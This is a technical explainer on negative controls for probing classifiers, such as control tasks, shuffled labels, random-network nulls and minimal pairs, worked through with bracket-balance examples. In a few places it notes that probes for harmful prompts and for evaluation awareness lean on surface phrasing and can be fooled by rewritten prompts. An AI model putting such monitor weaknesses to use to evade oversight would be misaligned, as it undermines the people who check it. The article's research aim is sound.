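# Negative controls for probes that test whether a model has learned a rule

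## What does a probe test, and why does it need a negative control?

Probing is a family of methods for finding out what a neural network represents internally. Researchers run the network on examples whose properties they already know, record the numbers it computes along the way, and train a small classifier, the probe, to recover the property from those numbers. If the probe also succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, researchers have some reason to think that the network carries information about the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) tentatively traces it to two 2015 studies that recovered grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Researchers now probe large language models for less clear-cut properties, such as whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true, or whether a prompt reads like a test.

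The property can also be a rule, meaning a condition that a text either satisfies or violates. Two examples are "the answer checks its facts" and "the brackets are balanced". The second is useful because nobody can dispute which texts satisfy it. A string of brackets is balanced if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and if, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. So `(()()())` is balanced, while `())(()()` is not, although it has four of each. There are 2⁸ = 256 strings of eight brackets, few enough to check a claim about a probe by counting. Of these, 70 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and 14 of those 70 are balanced.

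A high score from a probe for balanced brackets could mean that the network has learned the rule. It could also have another explanation, for instance that the network counts brackets but ignores their order, or that the probe computed the answer itself. Researchers use negative controls to distinguish these explanations. A negative control is a comparison in which the score should be low if the claim about the network is true, so a high score there suggests another explanation.

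### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or here single brackets). Each of its layers computes a vector for every token, and these vectors are called activations. Each vector has 64 numbers in the small networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained on bracket strings for *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and many more in a large model. Because the layers mix information between tokens, the last token's vector can carry information about the whole text, and many probes use only that vector.

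To train a probe, researchers collect positive examples, which satisfy the rule, and negative examples, which violate it. They run the network on all of them with its weights frozen and store the activation *h* at a chosen layer. Then they fit a classifier, the probe, to part of the data. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, s = w·h + b, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Fitting adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A nonlinear probe first passes *h* through one or two small layers of its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares the two kinds.

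The procedure has changed little since then. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a linear probe (a logistic regression) is trained to identify which of nine sentences the researchers injected into a model's activations at an earlier layer. The model's weights stay fixed, and the researchers measure the probe's accuracy on trials outside its training set. In one experiment they also split the data by passage, so that training on a passage could not improve the probe's accuracy on other trials with the same passage.

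A probe is a classifier that researchers use to measure how easily a property can be decoded from a representation (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022). They don't need a probe just to classify the inputs, since a few lines of code can check brackets.

Probe results are mostly reported as accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly at a given threshold on s. It depends on the mix of classes, so a "probe" that calls every string unbalanced labels 242 of the 256 correctly, or 94.5%. The AUC (area under the ROC curve, often written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards. The AUC does not depend on the mix of classes, and the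 probe that calls every string unbalanced gets 0.5. But because the AUC involves no threshold, it can't show whether a threshold is wrong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC on later versions of a model, but that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

### Probes built from a contrast

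Some probes involve no fitting in the usual sense. The simplest uses the difference between the average activation over the positives and the average over the negatives, v = μ₊ − μ₋, as a direction. A new input with activation h gets the score v·h, which measures how far h lies along that direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes this as the standard instrument for detecting whether a model registers that someone is testing it. In that case, the positives are prompts that announce an evaluation, and the negatives read like ordinary use.

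Probes are often built from paired examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its directions from only 16 pairs of prompts and evaluates them on four other datasets. The prompts in each pair share a task but differ in framing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), each pair is the same prompt with a positive answer, such as "Yes", appended to one copy and a negative answer appended to the other. The researchers first subtract the mean activation of each group, positive and negative, to remove the constant difference between the two answer words.

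A difference of means has little capacity to memorise labels. But it doesn't correct for a badly chosen contrast, because v includes every average difference between the two sets, even those unrelated to the rule.

Another kind of contrast uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. The score for an answer y is log₂ p(y | c₊) − log₂ p(y | c₋), where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer after a prompt, c₊ is a prompt that states the rule, and c₋ is one that leaves it out. If a fact-checked answer has probability 0.02 after c₊ and 0.005 after c₋, its score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. That score is hard to interpret alone, because the longer prompt may have made every careful-sounding answer more likely, including those that check nothing. Detecting this requires comparing the score with those of answers that break the rule.

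### Four things that "learned" can mean

When people say that a model has learned a rule, they may have any of these claims in mind:

- *Decodability.* A probe can recover from the activations whether an input satisfies the rule. This is the only claim that a probe score supports directly.
- *Origin.* Training put the information there, so the same network before training would not have it, or would have much less of it.
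- *Use.* The network's own later computation relies on the information. Testing this takes an intervention: remove or change the information and see whether the output changes.
- *Behaviour.* The network's outputs follow the rule on new cases, including cases unlike those it trained on.

A network can carry information relevant to a rule, and follow the rule, without using that information to do so. Li and colleagues found attention heads (components that determine how much one token draws on the others) whose activity on ordinary strings tracked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually went on to apply the balance rule to unfamiliar strings, so the pattern predicted behaviour well. But when Li and colleagues disabled heads, they found that some types suppressed the balance rule, so it would have been a mistake to say that the network followed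 the rule by means of those heads.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes a similar standard from philosophy. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. Decodability corresponds roughly to the first condition, which any mutual information above zero (any average reduction in uncertainty, however slight) satisfies. None of the conditions concerns the state's origin, which is reasonable for a theory of representation, but origin matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what a training run achieved.

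### What makes a control a control

Negative controls come from laboratory science. A biologist repeats an assay without the key ingredient, and if the assay still gives a signal, the ingredient did not produce it. In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) recommended the same reasoning to epidemiologists, who mostly observe people and cannot assign treatments. Suppose that people who had a flu vaccine die less often in winter. If they also break fewer bones, which the vaccine cannot prevent, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with, which may explain some of the difference in deaths.

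Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate Lipsitch and colleagues' two conditions for a negative control. The control must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the main result. Broken bones qualify as a control because general health affects them too.

Both conditions apply to probes. The control has to remove the rule as a possible reason for a high score and leave the other possible reasons in place. For a probe that supposedly reads balance, a string like `())(()()` is a good control for counting, because it is unbalanced but has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. An English sentence also lacks balanced brackets, but a low score on it rules out almost nothing, because it lacks everything else the positives have in common.

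According to *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, a control result near zero can come from biases that happen to cancel, and a biased control does not always mean a biased main result.

### The rival explanations

A probe may succeed because the probe itself, rather than the network, learned the rule. If the activations preserve the input completely, a powerful enough probe can compute from them anything that is computable from the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares this with training a classifier on a camera's pictures, since nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to classify images. Control tasks address this possibility by giving the probe arbitrary labels that it can only memorise.

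A probe might succeed on any network, trained or not. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a significant amount of information from networks with randomised weights, and such networks are the natural control for claims that the information came from training. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) probed small networks for nesting depth, the number of brackets still open at a given point, and the results show why this concern is serious. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so, as Jiang notes, a linear probe can easily read it from any representation that forms those counts. In the transformer, depth was already readable at the first layer.

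A probe may also rely on cues, which are features other than the rule that separate the positives from the negatives. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones and got above 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that used only which words and short phrases occurred, with no access to the network, mostly got above 95%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as benign. After a paraphrase that kept the harmless content but changed the phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, which indicates that the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

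*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes clearly outperformed a baseline that used only the words, on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A probe can evidently respond partly to a cue and partly to the property it is meant to detect, and its score doesn't show how much each contributes.

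Testing a probe on held-out data does not reveal whether it relies on a cue, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source and share the same cues. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports two probes for truth that both scored 1.000 on validation data, where the model was dealing with an ally. On the same new trials with a rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. As long as a model answers honestly, "this is true" and "this is what the model will say" receive identical labels, so no amount of such data can separate them.

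Finally, the model may represent the property without using it. Belinkov describes an experiment he did with Ravichander and Hovy on models whose training examples all had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not have helped with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. Better negatives would not have changed this result, because the representations did contain the information. Only an intervention on the network can test whether the model uses it.

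Because the rival explanations for a probe's score differ, one control is rarely enough. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small language model for categories of word meaning, runs three: a probe given only surface features of the tokens, such as length and frequency, a probe for random sets of tokens matched on those features, and a probe trained on shuffled labels. These controls work only if the labels are correct. Leaky negatives, which are labelled negative but satisfy the rule, can distort the score in either direction, by making a good probe look bad or by pushing a probe towards whatever else distinguishes the two sets.

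### What the negatives decide

Suppose a researcher labels strings of eight brackets, using the 14 balanced strings as positives and the 186 strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets as negatives. A rule for these strings is formally a choice of which of the 256 possible strings to accept. The labels fix that choice for 200 strings but not for the other 56, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. So 2⁵⁶ rules, about 72 quadrillion, agree with every label. Nearly all of them are absurd, but one is "equal numbers of each bracket", which is simpler than balance.

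The table gives the AUC of three idealised probes, each of which outputs 1 if a string satisfies its rule and 0 otherwise. The positives are always the 14 balanced strings.

| What the probe reads | Against the 186 with unequal numbers | Against the 56 with equal numbers, wrongly ordered | Against all 242 unbalanced strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
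| First bracket is an opening one | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The counting probe separates balanced strings perfectly from one set of negatives but not at all from another. It scores 0.88 when negatives are drawn at random from all unbalanced strings, and would score 0.94 for strings of forty brackets, because longer random strings are less likely to have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Using only negatives with equal numbers exposes the counting probe's failure, but, as the last row shows, it slightly inflates the score of a probe that looks only at the first bracket, because 35 of those 56 strings begin with a closing bracket.

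Li and colleagues deliberately created the same ambiguity when training whole networks. They trained 270 small transformers on a million strings of up to forty brackets, in which every positive satisfied both the counting rule and the balance rule and every negative violated both. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. One cluster of networks rejected most of these strings, as the balance rule requires, and another accepted nearly all of them. A third, smaller cluster judged the new strings by their first bracket. Those networks cannot have classified the training strings this way, because the heuristic would have failed on half of the training negatives. Every single-layer network ended up either counting or going by the first bracket.

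## Could the probe, or any network, produce the score without the rule?

Strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order can show that a probe's score comes from counting. They don't reveal whether the network or the probe computed the result, or whether training contributed to it. To find out, researchers can keep the same examples and give the probe either labels that no network could have learned or activations from a network that could not have learned the rule.

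### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their main example uses part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo first gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on context, then passes these vectors through two layers that take the rest of the sentence into account.

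The control task keeps the sentences and the activations but replaces the tags. Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary), drawing common tags more often than rare ones to match the real data. In their example, "ran" gets tag 10 and "cat" gets tag 37 in every sentence where they occur. They trained a new probe of the same design on these tags and measured its accuracy on held-out sentences. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

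The control tags were drawn at random, so no network can have learned them in advance, but a probe can learn them from its training sentences. If it can recognise "ran" from the activations and has memorised the tag for "ran", it will tag "ran" correctly in new sentences. It can only guess at words that did not occur in its training sentences. Control accuracy therefore measures how well a given kind of probe can recognise individual words and store an arbitrary answer for each. The same ability helps with the real tags, since many English words nearly always have the same part of speech.

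On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Adding the hidden layer raised the score by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. The nonlinear probe could have memorised its real-task answers for most words, though these scores don't prove that it did, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

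Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task (97.2%) but lowered control accuracy to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not help. At a rate of 0.4, selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1.

The probes also made different mistakes. The nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as the company name "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected a sign of plurality and a sign of a proper name separately, then combined them. If so, the probe constructed a distinction that was not itself in the activations.

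Selectivity is hard to compare between tasks because it depends on how difficult the control task is. Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical dependency, that is, which other word in the sentence each word attaches to. In the control version, a random choice fixes whether each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The nonlinear probe got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Choosing among three fixed behaviours is probably easier than parsing a sentence, so the negative value doesn't show that ELMo lacks grammatical information.

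### What selectivity did to the ranking of layers

Earlier studies had found that probes for parts of speech did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with an untrained network, which passes ELMo's word vectors through a layer with random weights. The table gives accuracies in percent and selectivity in points, with control accuracy calculated by subtracting selectivity from part-of-speech accuracy.

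| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Nonlinear: real | Nonlinear: control | Nonlinear: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The first layer gives higher accuracy, and the second gives higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify each word and use that to guess its tag. But selectivity can also rise because a layer makes words harder to identify, even if it represents parts of speech no better. Hewitt's blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, therefore presents the result as reopening the question of which layer is better.

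The top row matters more for the claim that ELMo learned anything about parts of speech from context. With the nonlinear probe, the random layer did slightly better than ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone might suggest that the second layer had learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer's probes had less access to word identities than the random layer's, and must have relied on something else to reach the same accuracy. I think this is plausible for the linear probe, but a nonlinear probe that still gets 88.2% on random tags has plenty of access to word identities.

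### A control task for brackets

A bracket string has no words, but its first four brackets can play the same role. There are 70 strings of eight brackets with equal numbers of each kind, and 14 of them are balanced. A probe could read only the first four brackets and memorise one answer for each of the 16 possible beginnings. It would do best by answering "balanced" after `((((`, `((()`, `(()(` and `()((`, and "unbalanced" after everything else. Those answers are correct for 63 of the 70 strings, or 90%.

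If a coin toss for each beginning sets the control label, the same memorising probe gets 100% on the control task, so its selectivity is −10 points. A probe that receives only a correct yes-or-no signal for balance gets 100% on the real task and, on average, about 63% on the control task. It does better than 50% because it can pick the more common control label among the balanced strings and among the unbalanced ones. Its selectivity is about 37 points, and a control task should produce this kind of large difference between the two probes.

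But a control task only tests memorisation of whatever received the random labels. Randomly labelling the beginnings of strings would not expose a probe that counts brackets, because bracket totals carry little information about how a string begins. The problem is worse for probes of whole prompts, because prompts rarely repeat. A researcher then has to assign the random labels to something that does recur, such as the topic or template, and the control's usefulness depends on that choice.

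Two later proposals address the same worry differently. Codelength counts the bits needed to describe the probe as well as the labels, and control functions scramble the activations instead of the labels.

### Why shuffled labels are a different control

Many researchers shuffle the labels at random across individual examples, so two occurrences of "ran" can get different tags. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) probed models that answer questions about images and included a test with randomly shuffled labels. The researchers called it a control task and cited Hewitt and Liang. In their view, good performance on the real task and bad performance with shuffled labels together support the probing results.

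If the labels are shuffled independently for every image, though, even a probe with unlimited capacity can only guess on new images, because nothing about a new image predicts its label. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe, which got 92.8% on random tags assigned to word types, would do no better than a weak probe on tags shuffled token by token. A low score on held-out examples with shuffled labels therefore can't show that the probe is too weak to have learned the task itself. The probe's accuracy on its training examples would be more informative, since it shows how many arbitrary labels the probe can store.

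Shuffling is still worth doing because it exposes mistakes in the procedure. If a researcher tries many layers and reports the one that scores best on the test data, the shuffled version will also score above chance. Shuffling also shows the chance level. The probe that calls every bracket string unbalanced still scores 94.5% after shuffling, because shuffling preserves the mix of classes, so someone who assumed that chance was 50% would notice the mistake.

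Shuffled labels can also serve as a control when researchers test a direction by adding it to a model's activations. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested directions for factors related to blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally, and compared them with a random direction and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label comparison is stricter because it shows what the whole procedure for building directions produces when the labels mean nothing.

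### Changing what the commands mean

A probe can also produce the score without memorising anything, by computing the answer itself from a record of the input. Testing the probe on random labels can't detect this, because random labels can't be computed from such a record.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, had to address this possibility. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a teaching language in which five commands steer a robot around a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Before each program, the training text included five pairs of grids showing the states before and after the program ran, but none of the steps in between.

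Jin and Rinard then had the model write programs and trained probes on its activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies, and the best probe reached 82.3. This could mean that the model keeps track of the robot, but the activations might instead contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. The probe, which trained on the correct answers, might then have learned to execute the list itself.

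To separate these explanations, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed the meanings of the commands. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five commands get new meanings; for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. They ran the same programs under the new meanings to get new correct answers, then trained new probes to predict those answers from the original activations. If the activations encode only the list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

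| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Nonlinear, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Scores fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard reject the explanation that the activations hold only a list. I agree that the pattern counts against it, but the size of the effect depends a lot on the comparison. When all commands change, four of the five turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction may be harder to work out even from a perfect list. That would exaggerate the drop. Swapping left and right keeps the difficulty about the same, but as Jin and Rinard point out, the robot's new path mirrors the old one unless obstacles interfere. A probe could read the true path and reflect it, which would make the drop too small.

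The strongest probe provides the weakest evidence about the model. Its score of 82.3 fell by only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, and it still scored 76.1 under meanings the model had never encountered. The argument therefore has to rest on the difference between the original score and these control scores, rather than on the original score alone.

The same control works for brackets. It makes `)` open and `(` close, relabels the strings and retrains the probe on the same activations. Each version has 14 balanced strings among the 256, and the two versions are equally hard for a probe that reads the string itself. The probe that memorises beginnings gets 90% of the 70 strings right in both. A counting probe also scores the same in both, since swapping the brackets doesn't change whether their numbers are equal. So if the probe does clearly better with the ordinary meanings, the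 activations must favour those meanings in some way.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Even a probe that adds no computation of its own may detect something that did not come from training. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on null models, which cannot have learned the rule. The simplest null models are networks with the same architecture and random weights.

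*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. The paper argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and it proposes a significance test based on null models:

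1. Choose a statistic, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Create B null models, for example by drawing new random weights B times.
3. Collect activations from each null model, train a new probe on them and calculate the same statistic.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

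Suppose a probe for balance has an AUC of 0.93 on a trained network, and 2 of 20 random networks reach 0.93 or more. Then p = (1 + 2)/(20 + 1) = 0.14, and the result is unremarkable. If none of the 20 reaches 0.93, p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

The added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the statistic, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so, ignoring ties, it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give, about 0.0099 with 100 null models.

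Testing several layers makes a false alarm more likely. If a network has 12 layers and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46% if the tests are independent. Dividing the significance threshold by 12 corrects for this, but then even a trained network that beats every null model can't pass with fewer than 239 null models. An alternative that needs fewer null models is to use the best accuracy across all layers as the test statistic, both for the trained network and for each null model.

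*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models each. One task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences and the activations of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

Random weights still give each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence reflects which words occur in it, and those words alone reveal a good deal about whether a reviewer liked a film. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so training did add something.

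The results for parts of speech were similar, except that BERT's middle layers did beat the random networks. The other layers contain this information too, because much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after a pass through random layers. The comparison measures how much more information training added.

### Which network is the right comparison?

The third task in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much a null model's score can depend on what it keeps from the trained model. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in all the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by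 the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

The paper describes the improvement as slight despite that large number. The random networks evidently had such similar scores that even a modest gain was many standard deviations away. A low p-value likewise shows that chance is a poor explanation for the gain, but not how large the gain is. Because the null models kept the trained word vectors, the test measures only what the later layers added. If their word vectors had been random too, the measured gain would also have included whatever geography the trained word vectors contain.

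The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null. Rotations do not work as a control for a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations. If Q is a rotation, then w·h = (Qw)·(Qh), so the new weights can cancel the rotation exactly and the probe's score stays the same. A rotation can test claims about individual neurons, or a probe whose weights stay fixed.

Probing partly trained networks is another option, and it shows when a property becomes readable. Jin and Rinard saved their model's activations about every 5% of the way through training. Over the second half of training, the probes' scores rose closely in step with the share of the model's programs that were correct, which ended at 92.4%. This fits the claim that the model learned to track the robot, but many other things must have improved over the same period.

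About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program, nine commands to pick up a marker, whatever the task. Probe scores were high in this phase because the probes had so few programs to learn. Using these early checkpoints as null models would therefore have given a misleadingly high baseline. Comparing against altered meanings avoided this problem, because probes did about equally well when the meanings of left and right were swapped, so the difference between the two scores was close to zero.

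### Training a network that has no use for the property

A probe can score higher on a trained network than on a random one for reasons that have little to do with the rule, since training may make many properties of the input easier to decode at once. To test whether a particular task taught the network a property, researchers would ideally compare it with a network that had the same kind of training but didn't need the property.

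Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built such networks in the experiment that Belinkov's review describes, reported in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained the networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One group trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, almost 70,000 of them, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison group trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense in both groups' sentence vectors.

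The results were almost identical. For one type of network, which averages its vectors over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training (guessing gives 50%). On whether the subject was singular or plural, the corresponding scores were 78.8% and 79.5%. The probe can't have got these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test data did not occur in its training data.

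Most of the information about tense came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A researcher who had probed only the original network might have wrongly concluded that it learned this information from the task.

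But 61.4% is still above chance, and the remaining accuracy didn't depend on the property being useful either. When the networks started with random word vectors, the probe scored 63.1% on those trained only on the past tense and 63.8% on the comparison group.

One weakness is that the researchers sorted the sentences automatically. For tense, their method agreed with the labels of the standard probing dataset only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained in the training data. They avoided this problem in an artificial task, where the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, regardless of the answer. A probe could still tell from the network's vectors whether a string contained a "c", with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate when the vectors had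 fewer dimensions, though the networks performed the main task equally well. Spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information the task doesn't require.

For brackets, the equivalent control would be to train a network on a different task, such as finding the longest run of opening brackets, using only balanced strings, and then probe it for balance. If the probe scores as high on this control network as on a network trained to recognise balanced strings, its score is no evidence that the latter learned the rule from its task.

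### What random networks leave in place

To support the claim that training put the information there, a probe must score higher on the trained network than on random networks. If it doesn't, the information may still be present. It may have been easy to read even before training, or the probe may have had so much training data that it could do well on any network. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which probes identified parts of speech with almost the same accuracy from trained and untrained networks. When the researchers reduced the probes' training data, accuracy was clearly higher on the trained networks.

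A random network is a demanding comparison because it preserves much of the information in its input. A random linear layer with at least as many outputs as inputs is almost always reversible, so a linear probe can read from its output anything it could read from the input.

For the same reason, random networks also preserve many of the cues in the data, and a cue that is equally easy to read with and without training can't produce a significant result. But the test doesn't protect against cues that training makes easier to read. Suppose that a linear probe on a random network can read only the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Balanced strings have a difference of zero, and the differences of the 242 unbalanced strings lie evenly on either side of zero, so this number gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. If the network then learns in training to check whether the two counts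 are equal, the probe can read the result of that check, and its AUC rises to 0.88. The trained network would easily beat a hundred random ones because of what it learned in training, but it would have learned to compare counts, not the rule, and would still accept `())(()()`.

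## How can negatives be made to differ from positives only in the rule?

Better negatives, unlike random networks, can expose a trained network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets but ignores their order. Against all 242 unbalanced strings of eight brackets, a probe that only compares these numbers has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives) of 88.4%. Against only the 56 unbalanced strings with as many opening as closing brackets, its balanced accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing.

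Those 56 strings are matched negatives. They violate the rule but share a cue with the positives (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets). A few lines of code can find matched negatives for brackets, but researchers have to construct them for rules about sentences, prompts or videos.

### Minimal pairs

One way to match negatives closely to positives is to make each negative by editing a positive. Swapping the third and fourth brackets of `()()()()` gives `())(()()`, which is unbalanced but has the same brackets everywhere else. Linguists call two sentences that differ in this way a minimal pair.

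In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used minimal pairs to test whether language models represent grammaticality. One pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Most of their English sentences came from two large benchmarks. One, BLiMP, has 67 datasets, each with 2,000 sentences built around one grammatical contrast. Their probes were differences of means, computed from the final-layer activations of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

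The pairs also supplied a negative control. For 40 of the BLiMP datasets, annotations mark the word at which the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong. Just before that word, neither sentence has broken a rule, even if their wording already differs, so a probe trained on activations from that point should not detect a violation. Accuracy there stayed within about 3 points of that of probes trained on shuffled labels. Li and Kim therefore counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled-label probes by at least 5 points and the difference was statistically significant.

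The edit that creates a minimal pair can itself become a cue. If every unbalanced string came from swapping the third and fourth brackets of a balanced one, as in the example above, a probe could get 100% by reading only the third bracket. A probe trained on "like" and "likes" might similarly detect something about verb endings. To check for this, Li and Kim tested each probe on held-out sentences from its own training dataset and on the other 39 datasets. At the final punctuation mark, the share of successful combinations of training and test datasets ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out combinations in which both datasets tested the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share by only 2.2 points on average. Detecting one kind of edit is unlikely to explain success on so many others, though probes were more accurate when the phenomenon stayed the same.

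### Reversing a cue that pairs can't remove

Some cues differ even within a minimal pair. Language models usually assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to its ungrammatical partner, so a probe for grammaticality might only be detecting how probable the sentence is.

Li and Kim tested this by reversing the usual relationship between probability and grammaticality in the training data. For each test dataset, they took grammatical training sentences from the least probable fifth of the sentences in the other datasets, and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then do badly on the test sentences, where the usual relationship holds. This is a harder test than matching because a probe that relied on probability would tend to give wrong answers rather than guess.

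Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. Strengthening the usual relationship in the training data had a similarly small effect, between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Both results are evidence against the idea that the probes mainly detect probability. However, successful probes in the five models with the strongest results averaged only 66.6% on English, about 17 points better than guessing, so a drop of 3 points is not negligible.

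Sentences can also sound wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar, for instance because they describe something absurd. When Li and Kim trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, accuracy fell by 1.06 points on average. They also tried removing such influences from the probe itself. If θ is the direction for grammaticality and φ is the direction for another property, such as plausibility, the adjusted direction is

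θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ,

which has no component along φ. The adjusted probes did about as well as the originals. That could have meant that the subtraction never removes much, so Li and Kim also subtracted an average of 26 directions from other grammaticality probes. This time the probes could no longer tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The two kinds of property still overlap somewhat. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on 11.2% of the datasets about other properties, compared with 55.9% when both datasets concerned grammar. Li and Kim conclude that their probes detect a mixture in which grammaticality dominates.

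### Crossing format with context

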